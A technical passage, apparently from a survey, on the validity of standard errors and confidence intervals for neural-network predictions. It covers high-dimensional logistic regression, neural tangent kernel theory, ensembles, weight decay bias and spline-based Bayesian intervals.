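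Sur and Candès obtain these quantities by solving three equations for the bias factor, the standard deviation, and a constant that rescales the test. The equations depend on the coefficients only through γ. In the limit, the estimate of a coefficient that is truly zero is still normal, but with the larger variance. The likelihood-ratio statistic becomes a chi-square variable multiplied by a constant above 1. At κ = 0.1, this constant and the bias factor both happen to be 1.17, and an uncorrected 5% test rejects about 7% of true null hypotheses. With the corrected constant, p-values fell below 5% in 5.03% of simulated samples at n = 4,000. The theory assumes independent normal inputs, but it also predicted the results of simulations with independent three-valued inputs that imitate genetic data.

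The cause is overfitting. With 800 coefficients, the model can use chance patterns to separate the two classes better than the true coefficients would, which makes the estimated effects too strong. If κ or γ is large enough, some combination of the inputs separates the classes perfectly and no finite MLE exists. When the inputs have no effect, this happens once p exceeds n/2, and stronger effects lower the threshold. Sur and Candès use this boundary to estimate the unknown γ. They fit smaller and smaller random subsets of the data until the classes become separable, then find the γ for which the theory puts the boundary at that subset's κ.

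Least squares is much less affected. With normal noise, its coefficients are unbiased for any p below n, and the classical covariance is exact if the Hessian is computed from the training inputs and σ² is estimated by dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n. The sandwich estimator has no built-in version of this correction. Its matrix G uses the training residuals, and overfitting multiplies their average square by 1 − p/n, so the estimated variance is about 20% too small at κ = 0.2.

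These results apply to the last layer of a classification network. If the earlier layers are fixed and produce 800 features for 4,000 examples, the last layer is a logistic regression with κ = 0.2. Real features are correlated, so the factors will differ, but there is no reason to expect the classical standard errors to be right.

Extensions to whole networks have so far concerned average error. Mei and Montanari (2022) derived the exact limit of the prediction error for ridge regression on random hidden units when the numbers of examples, inputs and units all grow in proportion. *Asymptotic Risk of Overparameterized Likelihood Models* (2021) gives an upper bound on the error of a penalised estimate in deep models where n and p both diverge. The bound applies to networks with a particular structure, such as many smaller networks in parallel. Neither result gives the distribution of a single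 prediction, which is needed for an error bar, or the counterparts of the factors 1.499 and 4.744 for a network with trained hidden layers.

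## Networks with more parameters than observations

Classical standard errors are already misleading for a logistic regression with one parameter for every five observations. Many networks have far more weights than training examples and fit every example perfectly, so the estimated noise variance is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. For very wide networks, a different theory gives the fitted prediction in closed form and separates the variance caused by the data from the variance caused by random initial weights.

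### What the formula returns after a perfect fit

If a regression network trained on half the squared residual fits all n outcomes exactly, every residual is zero, and so are G and the estimate of σ². Dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n does not help, because n − p is negative. The delta method therefore gives a standard error of zero at every input, even far from the data.

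This is wrong even at the training inputs. The prediction there equals the observed outcome, so its variance over repeated draws of the noise is σ².

The Hessian is the average of g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ plus a term that multiplies the network's second derivatives by the residuals. When the residuals are zero, the second term vanishes and the Hessian has rank at most n times the number of outputs. If a network with 11 million weights perfectly fits 50,000 images in ten classes, its Hessian has rank at most 500,000, so at least 95% of the eigenvalues are zero. Most of these flat directions are not symmetries, because moving along them changes predictions at new inputs but not at the training inputs. The range condition therefore fails at almost every new input. The pseudo-inverse assigns zero variance to these directions.

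Cross-entropy fails differently, because it has no finite minimiser when the network classifies every training example correctly. The simplest case is a model with one weight θ, the log-odds of survival, and 100 patients who all survive. If P is the estimated probability, then H = P(1 − P) and G = (1 − P)², which gives these standard errors for θ:

| θ when training stops | Standard error from H⁻¹/n | Standard error from the sandwich |
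|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 14.8 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 181 | 0.10 |

Neither column is usable. With small steps, θ grows like the logarithm of the training time, so the variance from H⁻¹/n grows in proportion to the training time. The sandwich standard error settles at 1/√n because G shrinks as fast as H². At θ = 10 its interval is 9.8 to 10.2, which excludes log-odds of 3.5, even though the corresponding survival rate of 0.97 would produce 100 survivors out of 100 about 5% of the time.

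### Very wide networks train like linear models

Take a network with one input and one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼx)

and draw its initial weights from a standard normal distribution. The derivative of f with respect to any one weight is of order 1/√m. If every weight moves by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by an amount of order 1, which is enough to fit the data. The second derivatives are also of order 1/√m, so the curvature of f contributes only about 1/√m over such small movements. A wide network can therefore fit its data while staying close to

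f(x; θ) ≈ f₀(x) + g₀(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the vector of initial weights, f₀ is the function that the untrained network computes, and g₀(x) is the prediction gradient at θ₀. This model is linear in the weights but not in x.

Training depends on the gradients only through their inner products,

k(x, x′) = g₀(x)ᵀg₀(x′)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this function in 2018 as the *neural tangent kernel*. In the example it is an average over m units, so for large m it is almost the same for every random initialisation. The kernel computed from the gradients of one finite network is called the *empirical* kernel.

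Lee and colleagues showed in 2019 that wide networks trained on squared error without a penalty follow this linear model. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, extended the result to training with the penalty (λ/2)|θ − θ₀|², which pulls the weights towards their initial values instead of towards zero. Earlier papers had used this penalty but only assumed that the linear model still applied. The proof for unpenalised training relied on the training error decaying to zero, which the penalty prevents. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues showed that the gradient of the penalised loss decays exponentially. The weights therefore stay within a bounded distance of θ₀ however wide the network is, and the gap between the network and its linear model shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the width, apart from logarithmic factors.

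The linear model has an exact solution. Let J be the n-by-p matrix of training gradients, K = JJᵀ the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k(x, X) the row of kernel values between x and those inputs. Minimising

(1/2n)|y − f₀(X) − J(θ − θ₀)|² + (λ/2)|θ − θ₀|²

gives θ̂ − θ₀ = Jᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)), and so

f̂(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X)(K + nλI)⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

This is *kernel ridge regression*, a standard method that predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values, applied to the difference between the training targets and the initial function f₀. The network's prediction is this sum plus f₀(x). If no training input resembles x, the kernel values are near zero, so the trained network's prediction stays close to f₀(x).

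### Data variance and training variance

Let a(x) = (K + nλI)⁻¹k(X, x), a vector with one entry per training example. The fitted prediction splits into two parts:

f̂(x) = a(x)ᵀy + [f₀(x) − a(x)ᵀf₀(X)]

The first part contains the outcomes and no initial function. For fixed inputs and noise variance σ², its variance is the data variance

σ²|a(x)|² = (σ²/n) g(x)ᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹H(H + λI)⁻¹g(x)

With random inputs, a(x) also varies between training sets, which adds to the data variance.

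The part in brackets is what training leaves of the initial function. In the limit of infinite width, f₀ is a Gaussian process with mean zero. If C is its covariance function, the training variance is

C(x, x) − 2a(x)ᵀC(X, x) + a(x)ᵀC(X, X)a(x)

Optimiser noise does not appear, because the theory assumes gradient descent on the full training set, in tiny steps, until convergence.

A *deep ensemble* averages M networks trained on the same data from different initial weights. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, show that its total variance is the data variance plus 1/M times the training variance. Adding networks reduces only the training variance. The spread between the networks does not measure the data variance, since they were all trained on the same outcomes.

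Huang and colleagues' measurements can be used to check this formula. With 16 inputs and 1,024 examples, the mean squared error was 3.16 × 10⁻³ for one network and 1.91 × 10⁻³ for an ensemble of two. Fitting A + B/M to these two values gives A = 0.66 × 10⁻³ and B = 2.50 × 10⁻³, which predicts an error of 1.16 × 10⁻³ for five networks. The measured error was 1.20 × 10⁻³. With 16 inputs, the predictions for the other three sample sizes are also within 4% of the measured errors. The predictions are much less accurate with fewer inputs, where the errors varied more between the ten repetitions.

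### The delta variance as a Gaussian-process variance

With a penalty, the most common way to repair the classical formula is to replace H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹, which always exists. The matrix inversion lemma turns the result into a formula in terms of the kernel:

(JᵀJ + nλI)⁻¹ = (1/(nλ)) [I − Jᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹J]

At a perfect fit, or in a linear model, H = JᵀJ/n. Multiplying by σ² and placing g(x) on both sides gives

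(σ²/n) g(x)ᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g(x) = τ² [k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + nλI)⁻¹k(X, x)], with τ² = σ²/(nλ)

The right-hand side is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with prior covariance τ²k and noise variance σ². The penalty is therefore equivalent to a prior under which each weight has variance σ²/(nλ) around its initial value. The identity is algebraic and holds at any width. It also replaces the inversion of a p-by-p matrix with that of an n-by-n matrix, which greatly reduces computation when p is 11 million and n is 50,000.

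This posterior variance is larger than the data variance by

(σ²λ/n) g(x)ᵀ(H + λI)⁻²g(x)

The extra term is the squared bias that the penalty causes, averaged over true weights drawn from the prior. If the initial function has covariance C = τ²k, this term also equals the training variance, so the posterior variance is the data variance plus the training variance.

Ordinary initialisation does not produce this covariance, because C corresponds only to the last layer's share of the kernel, whereas k includes every layer. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues therefore warn against reading the covariance of trained networks across initialisations as a posterior covariance. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) show that even if the initial function has the prior covariance, the variance of trained networks across initialisations is smaller than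 the posterior variance. For squared error, the difference is the data variance. They also derive a smaller variance for cross-entropy, using a linear approximation to the gradient of the loss.

### Two weights and one observation

The smallest example is the model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with a single observation at x = (1, 0) and a query at (0, 1). The prediction gradient at any input is the input, so H has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The kernel between the two inputs is their inner product, which is zero. Training therefore changes θ₁ but not θ₂, so the prediction at the query stays at the initial value of θ₂.

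The formulas give very different answers at the query:

- The data variance is zero, because no outcome at (1, 0) can affect θ₂.
- The posterior variance is σ²/λ, the prior variance of θ₂. With σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 the standard error is 1, and with λ = 0.0001 it is 10.
- The training variance is the variance of the initial value of θ₂, whatever the analyst chose it to be.
- The pseudo-inverse without a penalty gives zero.

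If the penalty pulls the weights towards zero, every training run that reaches the minimum predicts exactly zero at the query, so refitting on new data or from new initial weights gives a variance of zero. The posterior variance is still σ²/λ. It describes how far the true θ₂ might be from zero, not how much refitted predictions vary, and its size depends entirely on the penalty.

The choice of variance matters little at the observed input (1, 0), where the data variance σ²/(1 + λ)² and the posterior variance σ²/(1 + λ) differ by 1% for λ = 0.01.

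### A second network that cancels the initial function

Huang and colleagues use the closed form to build confidence intervals with a coverage guarantee. Their network has standard normal initial weights and the 1/√m scaling. They assume the network is wide enough for its gradients to stay constant, and that full-batch gradient descent in infinitesimal steps minimises the squared error plus λ|θ − θ₀|².

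Their method first removes the training variance. After training the network as usual, the analyst trains a second one from the same initial weights on the same inputs, with every outcome replaced by the average output of an untrained network. That average is zero in the wide limit. The closed form with y = 0 shows that the second network converges to

f₀(x) − a(x)ᵀf₀(X)

which is exactly the part of the first network's prediction that comes from its initial weights. Subtracting the second network from the first leaves a(x)ᵀy, the prediction of an ensemble with infinitely many members. The second network does not simply learn to output zero everywhere, because gradient descent stops at the nearest set of weights that fits the zeros at the training inputs. With 16 inputs and 1,024 examples, this pair of networks had a mean squared error of 0.74 × 10⁻³, close to the A of 0.66 × 10⁻³ that the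 smaller ensembles imply.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues achieve the same with one network. They shift its output so that training starts from a function the analyst chooses, which replaces f₀ in the closed form. The initial weights are still random, which matters because the kernel theory fails if they are all zero.

Once the initial function is gone, asymptotic normality returns. Huang and colleagues prove that

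√n (a(x)ᵀy − h*(x)) → normal with mean zero and variance σ²(x)

where h* minimises the expected penalised loss. The variance σ²(x) is the expected square of the influence function, which measures how the prediction changes when one example gets slightly more weight. It is therefore the sandwich delta variance again, now for a penalised model with infinitely many weights.

This requires λ to tend to a positive constant as n grows. The effective dimension is then at most E[k(x, x)]/λ, which is finite however many weights the network has. This introduces bias, because h* is a smoothed version of the true regression function. The theorem also requires bounded inputs and a kernel with more than d/2 continuous derivatives, where d is the number of inputs.

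### Intervals from a few trained networks

The variance σ²(x) has a closed form, but computing it requires inverting an n-by-n matrix. Huang and colleagues avoid the inversion with two methods that refit the pair of networks a few times.

*Batching* splits the data into B equal parts and trains a pair on each. The B predictions at x are independent and approximately normal with the same mean, so the interval is their average plus or minus a Student t quantile with B − 1 degrees of freedom times their standard deviation divided by √B. The *cheap bootstrap* trains a pair on all the data and then R more pairs on data sets resampled with replacement. The refitted predictions scatter around the original one about as widely as the original scatters around h*(x). The half-width of the interval is therefore the root-mean-square deviation of the R refits from the original, multiplied by a Student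 t quantile with R degrees of freedom.

Both intervals are valid in the limit even for B = 2 or R = 1, which takes only four trained networks. But the Student factor for one degree of freedom is 12.7, so the interval would be on average about five times as wide as one from a known standard error. The experiments used B = 4 and R = 4, which take eight and ten networks and give intervals that are on average 1.5 and 1.3 times as wide, respectively, as one from a known standard error.

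In the main experiment, the inputs were uniform between 0 and 0.2, the outcome was the sum of their sines plus noise with standard deviation 0.001, and the networks had 32n units per hidden layer. Huang and colleagues built 95% intervals at one central input for each of 100 simulated data sets. They compared them with intervals from dropout, a method that switches off random units at prediction time. Each cell shows coverage and then average width:

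| Inputs | n | Batching | Cheap bootstrap | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 98%, 0.044 | 98%, 0.057 | 93%, 0.056 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 96%, 0.015 | 97%, 0.021 | 96%, 0.029 |
| 16 | 128 | 95%, 0.107 | 99%, 0.157 | 99%, 0.157 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 95%, 0.039 | 97%, 0.055 | 87%, 0.076 |

Across the 16 combinations of sample size and number of inputs, coverage was 95% to 99% for batching, 97% to 100% for the cheap bootstrap and 86% to 99% for dropout. The cheap bootstrap averaged 98.7%, so its intervals are somewhat too wide. Eight times as much data made the batching intervals about 2.8 times narrower, consistent with a 1/√n rate.

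Outcome noise explains little of the interval's width. With two inputs and 1,024 examples, a quadratic regression would estimate the central value with a standard error of about 0.00006, while the batching interval is 0.015 wide. Most of the variation must come from other sources, such as the random positions of the inputs, the network's finite width and incomplete training. Refitting methods include this variation, whereas a formula that accounts only for outcome noise would have given intervals that were far too narrow.

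The theorem also does not cover the experiments, which use λ = 10⁻¹⁰ and ReLU units. At this λ, the bound on the effective dimension is in the billions, and the ReLU kernel has a kink where its two inputs coincide. The good coverage therefore supports the method but does not confirm the limit theorem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results strictly concern linearised networks and do not account for the error from finite width.

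They also tested the methods on three standard regression data sets (Boston, Concrete and Energy), adding artificial noise to the recorded outcomes and treating the original outcome at each test input as the truth. Over 40 repetitions at each of 15 test inputs, coverage was 97.5% to 100% for batching, 92.5% to 100% for the cheap bootstrap and 67.5% to 90% for dropout. These experiments test only the response to the added noise, because the inputs stayed the same in every repetition and the recorded outcomes already contain noise.

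### When the kernel does not stay fixed

The main objection to this theory is that practical networks change their features during training. This changes the kernel, so the closed form with the initial kernel no longer gives the fitted prediction. In the infinite-width limit under the 1/√m scaling, networks learn no features.

A linear network shows what controls the change. Let f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼbⱼx, with slope s = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ. Its kernel is κxx′, where κ is the average of aⱼ² + bⱼ² and starts near 2. Gradient descent in tiny steps, on any loss that depends only on the predictions, keeps κ² − 4s²/m constant. If s starts at zero, then

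κ = 2√(1 + s²/m)

Learning a slope of s = 3 raises the kernel κ by 0.45% in a network with m = 1,000 units and by 38% in one with 10. The kernel therefore stays nearly constant only if the function has to change by much less than √m. Training with cross-entropy on separable data drives s to infinity, so κ grows without limit at any finite width.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that in fully connected and residual networks too, the empirical kernel on the training examples moves away from the infinite-width kernel as training continues, however wide the network. Their experiments on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, were consistent with this result.

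A penalty repairs this. Plenk and colleagues prove that wide networks trained with cross-entropy follow their linear model if a penalty pulls the weights towards their initial values. Without a penalty, it is enough that every class has a positive target probability, as in *label smoothing*, which replaces the targets 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range. Their result concerns the logits. The kernel of the softmax probabilities changes during training even with these remedies. The fitted logits satisfy

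f̂(x) = f₀(x) + (1/(nλ)) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − P̂ᵢ)

where P̂ᵢ is the fitted probability vector for example i and yᵢ is its target. Squared error gives the same equation with the prediction in place of P̂ᵢ. For the 100 surviving patients, starting from θ = 0 with nλ = 0.01, the log-odds stop at 7.2, and the standard error from (H + λI)⁻¹/n is 3.5.

Plenk and colleagues also tracked the kernel at three inputs while a four-layer network learned to separate odd from even MNIST digits. The kernel diverged with ordinary labels, and with label smoothing it settled well away from its starting value. With a penalty of nλ = 0.01 it stayed almost constant, even at a fairly small width. A small penalty can therefore be enough to keep the kernel nearly constant, but this is not guaranteed for networks trained without a penalty or with one centred on zero.

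### The kernel of a trained network

One response to the objection is to compute the kernel from the gradients at the trained weights θ̂. The kernel then reflects the features the network has learned, and the linear model only has to be accurate near θ̂, so no assumption about width is needed.

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, take this approach. They linearise the trained network at θ̂, add normal noise with variance γ² to the weights, and train the linear model from there until it fits the data again. Repeating this gives a set of predictions with variance

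γ² [k(x, x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹k(X, x)]

This is the posterior variance with nλ set to zero inside the brackets. It equals γ² times the squared length of the part of g(x) that lies outside the span of the training gradients, which is the part the pseudo-inverse ignores. It is zero at every training input. No classical formula gives the scale γ from the data, so the analyst tunes it after training. The derivation covers squared error but not cross-entropy, for which the support is experimental.

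On the Protein regression data, Wilson and colleagues' method took 1.4 seconds, starting from a trained network, while a deep ensemble took 1,015 seconds. The method's calibration error, which compares the stated and actual frequencies of outcomes, was 0.002, against 0.011 for the ensemble. However, the ensemble had a slightly better likelihood on Protein and a clearly better one on the Kin8nm data. Wilson and colleagues also measured how well uncertainty separates familiar images from those of another data set, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, their method scored 0.90, the ensemble 0.88 and the single network 0.84. For MNIST digits, their method and the ensemble both scored 0.93.

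These scores show that the trained kernel ranks inputs sensibly, but they do not test whether its standard errors are correct, because new outcomes contain noise and γ is tuned.

Later papers use the same construction in physics and chemistry. *AdaptNTK* (2026) applies it to neural networks that model the energies of atoms. It treats the kernel of a finite trained network as a Gaussian-process covariance and uses the variance to choose new training data. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) studies networks that infer the distribution of quarks inside a proton. It computes the kernel at several stages of training and uses each one to check the linear model near the weights at that stage.

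The trained kernel accounts for small changes in the features, because g(x) includes the derivatives with respect to the hidden weights, but not for large ones. A network trained on other data, or from other initial weights, may learn quite different features, and a linear model around one θ̂ contains no information about them.

Evidence on the size of this missing part is indirect. In *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025) compared infinite-width theory with finite networks on two image data sets and on energy measurements from a particle detector. With enough training data, the ratio of the test loss's standard deviation across initialisations to its mean stopped depending on n, at both infinite and finite width. They infer that the infinite-width ratio may approximate the finite one. However, both ratios can be constant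 without being equal, and the test loss is an average over many inputs, so it can be stable while single predictions vary a great deal.

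## Weight decay and other regularisation

Weight decay adds λ to every eigenvalue of H, which normally makes the matrix invertible even when p exceeds n. The penalty also pulls the fitted weights towards zero, and the delta variance does not include the resulting bias. Error bars for a penalised network are therefore reliable only if this bias is small compared with the standard error, or if the bars are wide enough to allow for it.

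### The limit of a penalised estimate

The penalised estimate θ̂ minimises L(θ) + (λ/2)|θ|². Let θ_λ be the minimiser of the *expected* loss plus the same penalty. The classical proof still works with θ_λ in place of θ*. Since the gradient of the penalised loss is zero at θ̂, expanding it around θ_λ gives

0 = [∇L(θ_λ) + λθ_λ] + (H̄ + λI)(θ̂ − θ_λ)

Here and below, I is the identity matrix, not the Fisher information. The bracket is an average of n independent terms sᵢ + λθ_λ, which have mean zero because θ_λ minimises the expected penalised loss. By the central limit theorem the bracket is approximately normal. Solving for the error shows that θ̂ is approximately normal around θ_λ, with covariance

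Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹G(H + λI)⁻¹/n

Strictly, the middle matrix should be the covariance of the loss gradients. Their mean at θ̂ is now −λθ̂ instead of zero, so an exact formula subtracts λ²θ̂θ̂ᵀ from G. This correction is usually tiny.

The argument still requires a fixed p and an isolated minimiser θ_λ. Weight decay helps with the second condition. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, every pair (a, b) with the same product has the same loss, but the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) is smallest when |a| = |b|. The penalty therefore replaces each curve of equivalent weights with isolated points.

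### Bias against standard error

For a loss that is close to quadratic, the penalty moves the target by

θ_λ − θ* ≈ −λ(H + λI)⁻¹θ*

and it moves the prediction at x by g(x)ᵀ times this vector. If H is invertible and stays fixed, the bias is proportional to λ when λ is small, while the standard error is proportional to 1/√n. The bias is negligible if λ shrinks faster than 1/√n. If λ shrinks exactly at that rate, the bias and the standard error stay comparable however large n becomes. If λ is fixed, the bias eventually dominates, and the coverage of the true value tends to zero. An interval around the penalised prediction is then valid only for the prediction at θ_λ, just as the limit theorem of Huang and colleagues for very wide networks concerns a smoothed version of the regression function.

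Knight and Fu (2000), in *Asymptotics for Lasso-Type Estimators*, proved the middle case for linear regression. If √n λ tends to a constant c, then √n(θ̂ − θ*) tends to a normal distribution with mean −cH⁻¹θ* and the same covariance as without a penalty. In this limit the penalty adds bias without reducing variance, so ordinary least squares looks better. Knight and Fu consider this somewhat unfair to weight decay and also analyse the case where λ is fixed and the true coefficients shrink like 1/√n. The limiting covariance is then the penalised sandwich above, the bias is of the same order as the standard error, and a well-chosen λ can reduce the mean squared error. This analysis applies only if every coefficient is small, since the bias of any large coefficient remains.

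Comparing λ with 1/√n can mislead for an over-parameterised network, which has directions of almost every curvature. In a single direction with curvature h, true value θ and G equal to H, the ratio of the bias to the standard error is

λ|θ|√(n/h)

With 50,000 examples and λ = 0.0005, λ is about a ninth of 1/√n. For a true parameter value of 1, the ratio of the weight-decay bias to the standard error is 0.11 in a direction with curvature h = 1, but 11 in a direction with h = 0.0001.

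### Sampling variance and Bayesian variance

As in very wide networks, the penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on each weight. If L is the average negative log-likelihood, this prior has mean zero and variance 1/(nλ), and the posterior density is proportional to exp(−n[L(θ) + (λ/2)|θ|²]). The Laplace approximation replaces the expression in brackets with its quadratic expansion at θ̂, which gives a normal distribution with covariance (H + λI)⁻¹/n.

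When G equals H, the two variances in a direction of curvature h are

sampling: h/(n(h + λ)²)  Bayesian: 1/(n(h + λ))

The Bayesian and sampling variances are nearly equal when h is much larger than λ. At h = λ the Bayesian variance is twice the sampling variance. As h goes to zero, the sampling variance goes to zero while the Bayesian variance rises to the prior variance 1/(nλ), as at the unobserved input in the example with two weights and one observation.

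A prior chosen before seeing the data does not depend on n, so nλ is constant, λ shrinks like 1/n, and the bias disappears in the limit. If λ is held fixed instead, the prior narrows as n grows. With λ = 0.01, the prior's standard deviation is 0.1 at n = 10,000 and 0.01 at n = 1,000,000.

Some deep-learning implementations mix the two variances. Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, use low-rank approximations to compute three covariance estimates. One inverts H + λI, another inverts G + λI, and the third is a sandwich with G + λI in the middle. They point out that λI must accompany G if G is to stand in for the penalised Hessian, and that G alone is nearly always singular. Both points are correct when the formula inverts G, but the sandwich does not invert it. If G equals H, the extra term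 cancels one of the two inverses:

(H + λI)⁻¹(H + λI)(H + λI)⁻¹/n = (H + λI)⁻¹/n

This so-called sandwich is then the Bayesian variance. Nilsen and colleagues treat the delta method and the Laplace approximation as the same method. Close agreement between their three estimates would be little evidence of whether the model is correct, because all three reduce to 1/(nλ) in the many directions where H and G are almost zero.

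### One weakly determined direction

In a model with λ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and G = H, the penalty halves the estimate along a direction with curvature h = 0.01, since h/(h + λ) = 1/2. If the true value is 0.3, the estimate averages 0.15, a bias of −0.15. The sampling standard error is √(0.01/(10,000 × 0.02²)) = 0.05, and the Bayesian one is √(1/(10,000 × 0.02)) = 0.071. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals at four true values.

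| True value | Size of the bias | Coverage, sampling variance | Coverage, Bayesian variance | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 99% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 83% | 96% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 48% | 78% | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 15% | 41% | 0.16 |

Without a penalty, the standard error would be 0.1 and the coverage 95% in every row. The penalty improves the estimate when the true value is 0 or 0.1 and makes it worse when it is 0.2 or 0.3. The prior standard deviation is 0.1, so a true value of 0.3 is three standard deviations from the prior mean. If the true value were a random draw from the prior, the Bayesian interval would cover it exactly 95% of the time and the sampling interval 83% of the time.

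The penalty in this example is too strong for a true value of 0.3. The λ that minimises the mean squared error for that value is 0.0011, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.3. With this λ, the bias falls to 0.03, and the Bayesian interval covers the true value 95% of the time.

### Coverage averaged over inputs

Grace Wahba found in 1983, using smoothing splines, that Bayesian intervals can have good coverage even when nobody believes the prior. Smoothing splines are curves that minimise squared error plus a roughness penalty with weight λ. The fitted values are Ay, where y holds the outcomes and A is a matrix that depends on λ. The posterior variance at the i-th training input is the noise variance σ² times the i-th diagonal entry of A. Wahba (2016), in *Bayesian Confidence Intervals*, explains that intervals based on this variance work "on the average", not at each point.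 The 95% interval at a randomly chosen training input contains the true curve with probability of about 95%. In five simulated data sets with 100 training inputs each, the intervals covered the true curve at 91, 87, 91, 100 and 100 of the inputs.

The bias is fixed at any given input, but it is positive at some inputs and negative at others, so at a randomly chosen input it behaves like additional noise. The intervals work if the average posterior variance matches the average squared error, including the squared bias. A linear model with weight decay shows when this happens. Let hⱼ be the eigenvalues of H and θⱼ the true weights in the corresponding directions. Averaged over the training inputs, the posterior variance equals the mean squared error exactly if

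Σⱼ wⱼθⱼ² / Σⱼ wⱼ = σ²/(nλ), with wⱼ = hⱼ/(hⱼ + λ)²

The left side is a weighted average of the squared true weights, and the right side is the prior variance. Choosing λ to minimise the mean squared error gives the same equation with slightly different weights, wⱼ = hⱼ²/(hⱼ + λ)³. Both averages emphasise directions whose curvature is close to λ, so they are usually similar at the best λ. This is why Wahba insists that the chosen λ must be close to the error-minimising one. For the usual cubic spline, the average squared error at that λ is in theory between 27/32 and 1 times the average posterior variance. At the lower end, a nominal 95% interval would cover about 97% of the time.

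Douglas Nychka put the argument on firmer theoretical ground in 1988. An average can hide poor coverage in exactly the places that matter most. In a later paper, Nychka (1989), in *Smoothing splines as locally weighted averages*, derived the pointwise bias of the simplest smoothing spline, which penalises the squared slope. Away from the ends of the interval it is approximately

λ × (second derivative of the true curve)/(density of the inputs)

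This bias is negative at a peak and positive at a trough, and it is larger where data are sparse. The intervals are therefore too narrow where the curve bends sharply and too wide where it is nearly straight. The highest predicted risk and the best dose are both at peaks, so the average guarantee is of little use to an analyst who wants an error bar for either. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs far from the data, because it averages over the training inputs.

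### Simulations with penalised networks

*Prediction intervals for neural networks via nonlinear regression* (De Veaux, Schumi, Schweinsberg and Ungar, 1998) applies the penalised sampling variance to networks trained on squared error, adding σ² to get a prediction interval for a new outcome. In the paper's simulations, the classical intervals worked well with many training points but were unreliable on small data sets when training ran to convergence. Stopping training early could make the intervals too wide. Fitting with weight decay and using the penalised formula gave better intervals.

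Prediction intervals with good coverage are weak evidence that the standard errors are right, because the noise in a new outcome hides the bias. For example, suppose the prediction is the weight itself and the noise has variance 1. In the direction with a true value of 0.3, the sampling interval for the weight covers the true value 15% of the time, but the prediction interval covers a new outcome 94.7% of the time.

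The penalised formula also assumes that the network was at a minimum of the penalised loss. According to RDocumentation, one R function for neural-network prediction intervals, which cites the 1998 paper, uses a decay parameter (0.5 by default) when the training Jacobian is singular. If the network was trained without weight decay, the resulting interval is finite but does not describe the fitted estimate.

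### Intervals that hold at a given sample size

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares*, obtain the same variance formula without taking n to infinity. The training inputs are fixed, the outcomes are f(xᵢ; θ*) plus normal noise with variance σ², and θ̂ is any local minimum of the penalised loss. Differentiating the condition ∇L(θ̂) = −λθ̂ with respect to the noise zᵢ in outcome i shows how the weights respond to it:

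∂θ̂/∂zᵢ = (1/n)(H + λI)⁻¹g(xᵢ)

Multiplying by g(x)ᵀ gives the response of the prediction at x. The sum of the squared responses over all examples, times σ², is exactly the sampling delta variance, with the noise part of G in the middle. An inequality due to Pisier then bounds how far a differentiable function of normal variables can stray from its mean when its gradient is small. With probability at least 1 − δ,

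|f(x; θ̂) − E f(x; θ̂)| ≤ √((π²/2) ln(2/δ)) × (standard error) + a term of order 1/n

where the squared standard error is the expected delta variance. For δ = 0.05 the multiplier is 4.3, so the main term is about 2.2 times as wide as the classical 1.96 standard errors.

The bound assumes that the delta variance has light tails and that θ̂ is a differentiable function of the noise, but not that the network is close to linear in its weights. The differentiability assumption fails if a small change in one outcome sends training to a different local minimum. The method does not work for classification, because the outcomes are discrete. The bound covers only the distance to the *expected* prediction, because controlling the bias would need assumptions about the smoothness of the true function. For linear regression, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori work out this bias, which is the λ-dependent term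 given above.

They tested the method on smooth random functions with normal inputs and noise of standard deviation 0.1, using a network with 1,024 ReLU units. They set the bound to hold at all test inputs simultaneously with 99% probability. The baseline was a bootstrap interval from ten networks, each retrained on a resampled data set. The table gives average coverage and median width over five trials.

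| Inputs | n | Coverage, new bound | Width | Coverage, bootstrap | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 99.6% | 0.52 | 62% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 89.8% | 0.24 | 57% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 96.0% | 0.30 | 83% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 89.6% | 0.23 | 83% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 100 | 84.4% | 0.71 | 31% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 79.6% | 0.23 | 42% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 96.0% | 0.34 | 59% | 0.11 |
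| 100 | 20,000 | 94.4% | 0.30 | 61% | 0.11 |

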